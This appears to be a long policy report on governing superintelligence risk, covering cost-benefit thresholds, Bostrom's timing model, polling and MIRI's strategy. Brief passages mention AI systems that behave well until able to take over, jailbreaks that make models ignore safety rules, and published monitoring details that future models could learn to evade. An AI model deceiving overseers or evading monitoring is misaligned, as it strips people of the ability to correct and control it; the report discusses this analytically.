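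At that loss, a restriction costing $500 billion with the same effect would never be worth its cost, because its benefit would be only $10 billion even if arrival were certain. If the loss were $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, the restriction would be worth its cost if arrival were more than 50% likely.

| Measure | Cost over ten years | Cut in the chance of disaster | Loss | Pays if arrival is likelier than |
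|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity programme | $840 million | 1 point | $1 trillion | 8.4% |
| Capacity programme | $840 million | 0.1 points | $1 trillion | 84% |
| Capacity programme | $840 million | 0.05 points | $1 trillion | never pays |
| Capacity programme | $840 million | 1 point | $100 trillion | 0.084% |
| Restriction | $500 billion | 1 point | $1 trillion | never pays |
| Restriction | $500 billion | 1 point | $100 trillion | 50% |
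| Restriction | $500 billion | 10 points | $100 trillion | 5% |

The programme's cost is the least uncertain input. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes a stronger CAISI, estimates it at $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. With those figures, the threshold becomes about 8% to 18%. IFP estimates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. The threshold would then be 85%, unless the extra money also cut the risk further.

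Discounting at 3% a year, with the loss at the end of the decade, raises the threshold only from 8.4% to 9.6%. Benefits that don't depend on superintelligence matter more. If the programme also prevented $40 million a year of ordinary cybercrime, its net cost would fall to $440 million and the threshold to 4.4%.

The least certain input is how much the measure cuts the risk. Nobody has measured how far an agency like CAISI lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so the one-point figure is an assumption. The effect would be close to zero if ministers ignored the agency's findings, and if the agency made a disaster more likely, no estimate of *p* or *V* could justify it. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows what people must disagree about. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is 30% likely but opposes an $840 million programme must believe that the programme would cut the risk by less than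 about 0.3 points, or that the loss would be well under $1 trillion.

### Can extinction have a price?

American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4,400 trillion. The $500 billion restriction would then be worth its cost even if superintelligence were only 1.1% likely to arrive.

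The total isn't a real price, because the $13 million comes from how much people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of dying. It doesn't measure what they would accept in exchange for everyone's death, which would leave nobody to compensate. The total is also many times the country's wealth, and it leaves out foreigners and everyone not yet born.

Every decision about the restriction implies a price for human lives, even if a government refuses to name one. If a government thinks dangerous AI is 50% likely, expects the restriction to cut the risk by one percentage point and still rejects it as too expensive, it is valuing the lives of everyone alive at less than $100 trillion. Few people would accept that figure. The government could reasonably respond, though, that it doubts the restriction would cut the risk by that much.

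The restriction may also cost far more than $500 billion if it delays medical advances.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served people well might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom therefore asks what timing would be best for people alive now. This person-affecting standpoint gives no weight to bringing future people into existence.

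In the simplest version of the calculation, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it at once lengthens the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* can be as high as 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

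Waiting also gives researchers time to make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before superintelligence arrives, which implies an average of 40 more years of life, and that safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by more each year than a person's chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes about two percentage points of risk, but the chance of dying and missing a successful launch is almost as large, so the best delay is only eight months.

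The table gives the best delay for several combinations.

| Yearly fall in risk, as a proportion | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

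Delays are longest when safety work proceeds at a moderate pace. They are short when the work is very fast, because it is soon finished, and often short when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

Bostrom concludes that this pattern holds up well under other assumptions, but some results change a great deal. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay in the basic version is zero. It rises to 29 years if each future year is valued 3% less than the one before. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay returns to zero, and adding a moderate dislike of gambling raises it to 4.4 years. Even the longer delays leave a lot of danger. With all three adjustments and a risk that starts at 50% but falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when there is still a 21% chance that everyone dies.

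A further version separates the time before AGI exists from the time after. Researchers can learn more once they have the system to study, so Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls at 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If AGI is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then, the best pause once it exists is nine months for a risk that starts at 20%, and 1.3 years for one that starts at 50%. If people could also choose when AGI arrived, the best policy in both cases, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to reach AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

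This is an argument against slowing AI down now, but it does not support leaving governments out. A leading company could pause alone only until a rival caught up, and Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months. A pause of more than a year would therefore need a government, or an agreement between governments. He suggests that the United States and China might temporarily suspend large training runs while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. Somebody would have to prepare those inspections well before AGI existed.

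Bostrom stresses that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He warns that a pause could come too early and make people less willing to pause when it would help, or that it could become a permanent ban.

### Replies to Bostrom

Much of the criticism concerns whose interests the calculation includes. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom doesn't discuss.

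One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong added that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view isn't his whole ethics, and that governments in practice care much more about current citizens than about all possible future people. That is true, but governments also plan for people who aren't born yet, and hardly any politician would be indifferent to a painless extinction.

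The best wait is much longer if future generations count. Ordinary deaths then no longer drive the timing, because humanity survives them. The danger in waiting is instead that something else, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, destroys humanity first. Suppose the chance of that is one in 1,000 each year, and the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Delaying the launch about 38 years, until the risk is below 1%, would then give humanity the best chance of surviving. In Bostrom's simplest version, the wait was 9.4 years, with a 19% risk remaining.

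Counting future generations doesn't always require such a low risk. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) counts them, and Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If other dangers had a one in 200 chance of ending humanity each year, the same example would give a wait of 23 years and a remaining risk of 4.5%. Binder points out that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more than this. Bostrom's calculation may therefore be a better guide to what an ageing company leader or head of state would be tempted to do than to what a government ought to do.

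The person-affecting view doesn't always favour speed, either. If medicine without superintelligence cut death rates as far as superintelligence could, far fewer people would die because of a delay. With AGI available now and a starting risk of 80%, this lengthens Bostrom's best pause from about six years to 18. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, which is about as long as the best pause in the simplest version of Bostrom's model when the risk starts at 80% and falls by a tenth a year. Much of the disagreement about timing is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence is and how quickly safety research can reduce that danger.

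### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If extinction is bad enough, even a minute chance of preventing it seems to justify almost any expense. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Häggström cites a 2013 estimate by Bostrom that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as 100 million lives. At $13 million a life, that would justify spending more than ten years of the world's output. Häggström was already uneasy in 2016 about politicians taking such calculations literally.

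Bengio replies that the probabilities aren't tiny. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. Bengio adds that the argument doesn't depend on infinite losses, because AI could do unacceptable damage well short of extinction.

That is enough to reject the comparison with Pascal's wager as a reason to ignore the danger, but not to justify every measure. The probability that matters for a policy is the chance that it prevents a disaster, which can be tiny even when the disaster is likely. In the break-even example, superintelligence has an 8.4% chance of arriving, and the programme cuts the risk of disaster by one percentage point if it does, so the programme has about a one in 1,200 chance of preventing a disaster. Governments often act on odds like that. American nuclear regulators, for instance, aim to keep the chance of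 severe damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year.

The reasoning becomes unreliable when the effect is so small that nobody can tell whether it is positive or negative. Someone could claim that a ban on superintelligence has a one in a billion chance of saving humanity, and someone else could claim the same for a crash programme to build it first. If the assumed loss is large enough, both measures would seem worth their cost. A government can guard against this by checking whether a measure would still be worth its cost if the loss were an ordinary catastrophe, and by asking for evidence that it would reduce the risk at all. The capacity programme would be worth its cost if the loss were $1 trillion, though its supporters still need evidence that it would cut the risk by one percentage point. The $500 billion restriction would not be worth its cost at that loss, so its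 supporters have to show that the loss would be far larger or that the restriction would cut the risk by much more than one point.

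## Can early warnings make the danger worse?

Even a cheap government programme is a mistake if it makes a disaster more likely, and so is a warning. People who take superintelligence seriously have worried for years that drawing attention to it could backfire. Governments might hear that the technology is powerful and rush to build it. The public might stop listening if nothing terrible happens for a while. Talk of extinction might draw attention away from the harm AI already does, lead to laws that miss the main danger, or make the subject partisan.

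### Racing

It is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, simeon_c (2022) therefore advised people who expected AGI before 2030 not to publicise the risk widely, in case governments joined the race sooner. simeon_c was only 60% sure that this advice suited short timelines better than long ones, and thought it no longer applied once governments were discussing AGI. In *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, Mikhail Samin feared that intelligence agencies would hear points about what AI can do "ten times louder" than points about the danger.

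The effect of a warning depends on which danger officials take from it. Officials who conclude that nobody could control a superintelligence would see nothing to gain from building one first. But if they conclude that it would be a decisive weapon in a rival's hands, they have a strong reason to build their own, as happened with the atomic bomb. Many warnings about superintelligence contain both ideas, and the people giving them can't choose which one officials remember.

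Talk of an AI race can do damage even before there is one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) covers the risks of both the race narrative and a real race, including conflict and cutting corners on safety. A country that believes its rival is racing has a reason to skip safety tests, even if the belief is false. The rival may then notice and skip its own. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the talk partly reflected real events, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI. They thought researchers could help by describing the technology in ways that encouraged countries to cooperate.

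Warnings have already spurred some people to build AI, though these were founders and investors rather than officials. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, one of their first big investors, through a 2010 conference run by Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In a May 2015 email later made public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI and that someone other than Google should get there first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI and had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

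Some funders who were worried about AI risk also put money into companies developing advanced AI. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of the early research on AI risk, committed $30 million to OpenAI in the hope of influencing its approach to safety. Some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, largely because of concerns about safety. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped to set up a Cambridge centre for the study of extinction risks, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

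It is harder to say how much difference this made. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted nobody to build AGI, and Google was investing heavily in AI in any case. But at three of the leading AI companies, people who feared the technology provided some of the early money or helped motivate the founders. The companies' founders and funders often argued that careful people should build AGI first. A government official could easily find the same argument persuasive.

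There is much less evidence that warnings have made governments race. One writer who worried about AGI had been slightly against talking to governments about it, fearing they would invest in it. ChatGPT changed the writer's mind because it set off a race without help from safety advocates. Talking to governments then seemed to the writer one of the best options left, mainly so that they could respond within weeks if an AI system did something frightening.

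Race rhetoric is now common in government. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). But a president who had never heard of an intelligence explosion might also want America to lead in a technology that earns its companies $100 billion a year. Nobody has shown that warnings about superintelligence, rather than AI's obvious commercial and military value, produced this policy.

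Voters have been less keen on racing than their leaders. In September 2023, YouGov polled 1,118 Americans on the argument that the United States should build superintelligence before China does. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that the poll worded this argument in five different ways, and most respondents rejected it each time. In a 2024 poll published by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach over a race.

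By September 2026 opinion was more mixed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults, found that most wanted to slow AI down but also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A government could do both only if China slowed down too. Fox News (2026) found in May that about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

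Keeping quiet about AGI to avoid a race made some sense when few officials had heard of it. That reasoning is weak now that officials know about AGI, but advocates still have reason to be careful about describing a particular system as a decisive weapon.

### Crying wolf

In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. Ó hÉigeartaigh shared their concern but worried that the warning had come too soon. He thought AI capable of such a disaster was probably more than ten years away. If so, he predicted, people in 2028 would have seen many benefits from AI and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would start to look silly. The public would then have stopped listening by the time the danger became acute. He compared the 2023 alarm to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book whose warnings of economic collapse many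 people later treated as a joke.

He didn't conclude that the warnings were wrong. He wanted advocates to say openly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and to work with researchers who studied AI's present harms, because those researchers would probably look right in 2028. Some people who discussed the forecast with him doubted that anyone would relax, because AI would keep doing impressive new things. Others replied that a product can be impressive and still seem harmless, and that people who enjoy using it will be less willing to believe it is dangerous.

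Two years before Ó hÉigeartaigh's date, most Americans don't find the alarm silly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." A burst of news about rogue AI agents shortly before the poll may have temporarily raised those figures, so a longer series is a better test. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in both 2023 and June 2026, while the share who were more excited than concerned slipped from 10% to 9%.

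This shows that the public hasn't tired of the subject, but it doesn't refute Ó hÉigeartaigh's reasoning. He was describing what would happen if progress was slow, and progress has been fast, so a real test would require several years in which AI hardly improved. If many forecasters name 2027 and nothing dramatic happens that year, some of the ridicule he expected could still come. A little came in early 2026, when Marcus mocked the record of people who had predicted doom.

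The problem is partly unavoidable, because an accurate warning about an unlikely event usually looks false afterwards. If experts correctly put the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 10%, nine times out of ten the decade ends without one. People who remember only that experts predicted disaster will think the experts were wrong. Stating the probability helps, and so does asking for measures that would be worth having even if no catastrophe happened.

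### Distraction from present harms

Researchers who study biased algorithms, fake images and other current problems have often complained that talk of extinction distracts from these problems. Some add that this suits AI companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical disaster than their existing products. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 participants.

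Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. Every other participant saw five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines and introductions were based on real news stories, and Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

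The extinction headlines made people take catastrophic risks somewhat more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't make people worry less about AI's immediate capacity for harm, and in the first experiment ratings of that capacity rose by 0.18 points. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

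In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment, which had more participants, partly to check such results, and the effect disappeared.

The experiments are good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about two things at once. They provide little evidence about institutions, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because reading five headlines is very different from deciding how to spend a research budget. A regulator with ten inspectors who assigns five of them to superintelligence has only five left to check hiring software. It is still unclear whether anything like this has happened on a large scale.

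Critics also argue that extinction talk distracts people indirectly, by making AI sound powerful and so attracting investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development that followed made people more worried. This explanation fits the investment boom after 2022 better than the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind, when AI companies had much less to sell and fear of AI did attract some of the people and money.

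Present harms also seem able to attract attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that very few people searched the internet for "AI regulation" after the big extinction warnings of 2023. Searches rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In the October 2026 survey covered by the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

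### Rules that miss the danger

Some advocates avoid mentioning extinction and campaign on more familiar problems instead. Samin thought this could be worse than doing nothing. Suppose a legislature hears only about bioweapons and "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and passes a law against both. A company then spends $2 billion solving those two problems, complies with the law and keeps building more powerful systems. The law has no effect on a system that behaves well until it can take over.

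Correcting the law might then be harder than passing a better one in the first place. Advocates would have to go back to the same officials and admit that they had been worried about something else all along. They would also need to persuade everyone who had supported the law because they expected to enjoy AI's benefits once companies fixed the jailbreaks. Samin has since changed his mind about some of this and says the essay no longer fully represents his views.

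One reader of the essay answered with a calculation. It assumed an 80% chance that AI develops gradually, in which case imperfect rules would have a 50% chance of preventing disaster. They would have no chance if AI develops suddenly. A more radical strategy would have a 5% chance in either case. The imperfect rules would therefore have a 40% chance overall, and would remain the better choice unless their chance of working in the gradual case fell below about 6%. However, the numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out Samin's main worry, that weak rules might get in the way of strong ones.

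Part of what Samin described has happened. When the US government cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026, it limited who could use the model but didn't stop the company from developing a more capable successor. There is less evidence that narrow rules block broader ones. Sanders proposed banning superintelligence altogether after California had passed SB 53 and when Congress was already considering the FRONTIER Act. His bill may well fail, but the earlier measures didn't keep the subject off the agenda.

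Soares makes the practical case for candour in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* Soares, who leads MIRI, which has turned from research to public advocacy, has met many elected officials since 2023. At one dinner, people concerned about AI raised the subject of terrorists using it, and an elected official replied that he was much more worried about self-improving AI wiping out humanity, perhaps within three years. Soares thinks people notice when advocates give reasons they don't really believe. These meetings show that some officials will listen, but those who agree to attend are probably more open to the idea than most.

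### Which messages work

Trippenbach and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about the general public. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Fifteen times, each person picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about extinction ranked last overall and last or second-last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their lives.

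Their method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether the lowest-ranked message persuades nobody or just fewer people than the best one. It also doesn't show what people will support once they are involved. A parent who joins a campaign about chatbots and children may want age limits but have no interest in a treaty on superintelligence, which is close to what Samin feared.

A longer discussion can shift opinion more than a slogan. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70% during the event. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described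 experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience was already unusually worried, the study had no control group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

How people respond to a warning also depends on who gives it. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) told respondents that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Company leaders are a poor choice of messenger in any case, since a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in them.

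### What people want, and whether the parties are splitting

Few Americans want companies to build superintelligence under present conditions, but the number who want to ban it depends heavily on what alternative they are offered. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, who first read that "superhuman AI" would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop it before confirming that it was safe and controllable, including 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns against superintelligence. Respondents read that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only weeks, but also that supporters expected enormous benefits.

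The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, shows that support for a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's depends heavily on the alternative offered. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% preferred the ban, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. In January 2025, when the institute asked Americans to choose between a ban and no regulation, 48% chose the ban, with almost no difference between the parties, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. The two surveys sampled slightly different groups, so the rise to 63% is only a rough guide to how opinion changed.

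Worry about AI has become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

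The gap is smaller on some policy questions. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) found that majorities in both parties support strict regulation. The AI Policy Institute found almost no gap on building AI smarter than people. The table compares these results with others from 2026. In the September poll, the party columns show how people voted in the 2024 presidential election.

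| Poll | Position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | AI will "threaten the future of humanity" | 56% | 60% | 53% |
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | The government should strictly regulate AI | 58% | 66% | 54% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate control" | 82% | 84% | 83% |
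| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, rather than no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | "More concerned than excited" about AI in daily life | 52% | 56% | 49% |
| Public First for Politico, reported by Blaze Media, September 2026 | Pause AI development to reduce the risks | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| AP-NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | AI is developing "too fast" | 64% | about 75% | about 50% |

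The agreement on smarter-than-human AI is probably a little exaggerated. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, and few would defend uncontrollable machines. Supporting a pause means accepting a downside, and the gap on that question is 14 points. Even so, Trump voters supported a pause by 44% to 40%.

Warnings about superintelligence may not have caused the partisan split. Pew Research Center found that Republicans were the more worried party in every year from 2021 to 2024. The share of Republicans who were worried peaked at 59% in 2023 and had fallen to 50% by 2025, after a Republican president who opposed AI regulation took office. Voters often adopt the views of their party's leaders, which would explain the drop at least as well as a reaction against the warnings. The partisan pattern also varies with the question asked. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform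 our lives* reported an early March 2026 poll in which 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters.

Advocates may not need to settle the argument about extinction to win support for modest rules. Engagious tested six policies, including an emergency "kill switch" for AI and tighter export controls on chips, and found that people supported them whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. That is encouraging for measures that require little sacrifice from voters. A long pause or a ban would mean giving up medical advances and economic growth, and voters would be much less likely to accept that without believing in the danger.

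## Should alignment and control research be left to small groups?

Advocates would not have to persuade voters if a few researchers could make superintelligence safe by themselves. For about twenty years, many of the people most worried about AI hoped for this. By 2026 the best-known group among them had given up this hope, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked the US government for help.

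Some of the small groups are independent nonprofits such as MIRI, which can say what they like but often can't examine the most capable systems. Others are safety teams inside AI companies, which have access to the systems but work for employers that make money by releasing them.

### Plans that need everyone, a majority or a few

Yudkowsky (2008) made the best-known case for small groups in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter he drafted in 2006. He sorted plans for dealing with AI by how many people have to cooperate. Some plans need everyone, such as a worldwide promise never to build superintelligence, which fails if one laboratory breaks it. Others need most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature or the countries of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place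 to do a particular job.

Yudkowsky thought plans that need everyone's cooperation were unworkable. Plans that need a majority can succeed, but they take decades of building a movement and depend on luck and on what the public is already willing to hear. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing world politics, so he usually preferred local strategies.

This reasoning holds only if one group's success would protect everybody. That would happen if the group built the first superintelligence and used it to stop dangerous ones, or if it found an alignment method so cheap that every developer adopted it out of self-interest. But if the safe method makes AI slower or more expensive, a rival can ignore it, and the group has no power to make the rival comply.

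Yudkowsky thought it would be enough for most developers to be careful if the first powerful AI couldn't cause a catastrophe by itself and well-behaved systems could hold off the others. Legislation might then help, for instance by requiring researchers to report how they were making their systems safe. He doubted that these conditions would hold because he expected the first powerful AI to become far more capable than everything else. His case for small groups therefore depends on the same prediction that he and Hanson argued about in 2008. As long as several companies' systems remain similarly capable, one group's success protects much less.

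A group that built the first superintelligence would also decide on everyone's behalf what the system should do. Researchers have no mandate to make that choice. An elected government has a better claim, but only for its own citizens. A local strategy is quick because it doesn't require anyone else's agreement, but that is also the main moral objection to it.

### Would public money spoil the research?

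Yudkowsky also warned in his chapter that if a large foundation offered $100 million for research on safe AI, a thousand scientists would at once rewrite their grant proposals to mention the subject. He expected that few of them would care about it, since they had shown no curiosity before anyone paid them, and that the field would fill up with false solutions. He thought the people who worked on the subject while it was unfashionable were at least sincere. He reached this conclusion reluctantly and wished that money could solve the problem.

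The warning made sense in 2006, when researchers had no powerful systems to experiment on and a grant committee could hardly tell good work from bad. In 2026 a researcher can measure whether a method makes an existing model cheat less, so funders have more evidence to judge by. They still can't test whether the method would work on a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky's worry is still reasonable there. Private funding has a similar weakness, because a company can count ordinary product testing as safety research.

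Small groups never had much money. MIRI raised $946,981 from 345 donors in its 2018 fundraiser, short of its second target of $1.2 million (MIRI, 2018). It had other income, but the fundraiser brought in less than a hundredth of the sum in Yudkowsky's example. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), a guide for donors, described MIRI as the largest group devoted purely to existential risk from AI. The guide also expressed concern about how much the whole field depended on one person at its most important funder.

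The field has grown since then but is still small. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research. Such counts are rough because it is often unclear whether someone at an AI company is doing safety research or improving a product.

Britain has the clearest example of public funding. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, opened a £15 million fund called the Alignment Project, offering grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the contributors, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. That is more than twice the entire 2026 budget of CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, but OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about as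 much as the whole fund every three hours at their July 2026 rate of revenue.

A fund like this avoids some of the faults of both systems. Companies pay for part of the research, while a public body with technical staff picks the projects. But the fund can't give outside researchers access to unreleased models, which some of the most important research requires.

### The case for secrecy

MIRI took the idea of a small group further in 2018, when it stopped publishing most of its research. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected publication to have a specific safety benefit.

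One reason was that a discovery about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared such discoveries to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps track of how large the rounding errors in a calculation could be, which makes results more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. An insight into how to give an AI system a particular goal might resemble either one, and it could take years to find out which.

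The other reasons had to do with how people think. Soares and his colleagues noticed that they were avoiding whole lines of thought because the results might be unsafe to publish. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside the group. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time they could spend coming up with better ones. Soares believed that this kind of conceptual progress often comes from small communities. His example was Michael Faraday, who explored electricity and magnetism by intuition and filled hundreds of pages with notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations.

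The example counts against the policy as well. Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday, and if Faraday had kept his results to himself, Maxwell would have had to start again. Soares accepted that MIRI would eventually have to release its findings, and he expected waiting to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and evaluate researchers, it would get less outside criticism, and donors would have less evidence that the work was worth supporting.

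Soares also thought publishing was less dangerous if AGI was close, because a new theory would then have little time to influence how companies built it. Fear of spreading dangerous ideas was therefore a better reason for secrecy in 2018, when AGI might have been decades away, than it is for similar theoretical work now.

Bostrom had already argued that openness was too broad to support or oppose as a whole. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he considered openness about source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He thought sharing safety techniques and goals was probably good for people alive now and for future generations. Sharing code and scientific findings could be dangerous in the long run, because it helps rivals catch up. A developer with a two-year lead can spend a year on safety and still finish first.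 If openness cuts that lead to two months, the developer could lose the race by using any safety method that takes longer than that.

Openness also lets outsiders study the real systems, which matters more as AI becomes stronger. A government deciding what to fund could apply Bostrom's distinction fairly directly, by requiring grant-holders to publish ways of making AI safer but not code that would make it more capable. The hard cases are those that worried Soares, where a single idea would make AI both safer and more capable.

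Publishing control research helps developers learn which kinds of oversight work. But a detailed description of how one company watches its AI systems could help an attacker, and future models might learn it from their training data. It makes sense to publish general findings and test results widely and give the details only to people who need them.

### Why MIRI turned to politics

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the secret research programme MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for something better. In 2023 it made policy and public communication higher priorities than research, and its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the reasons for the change in January 2024.

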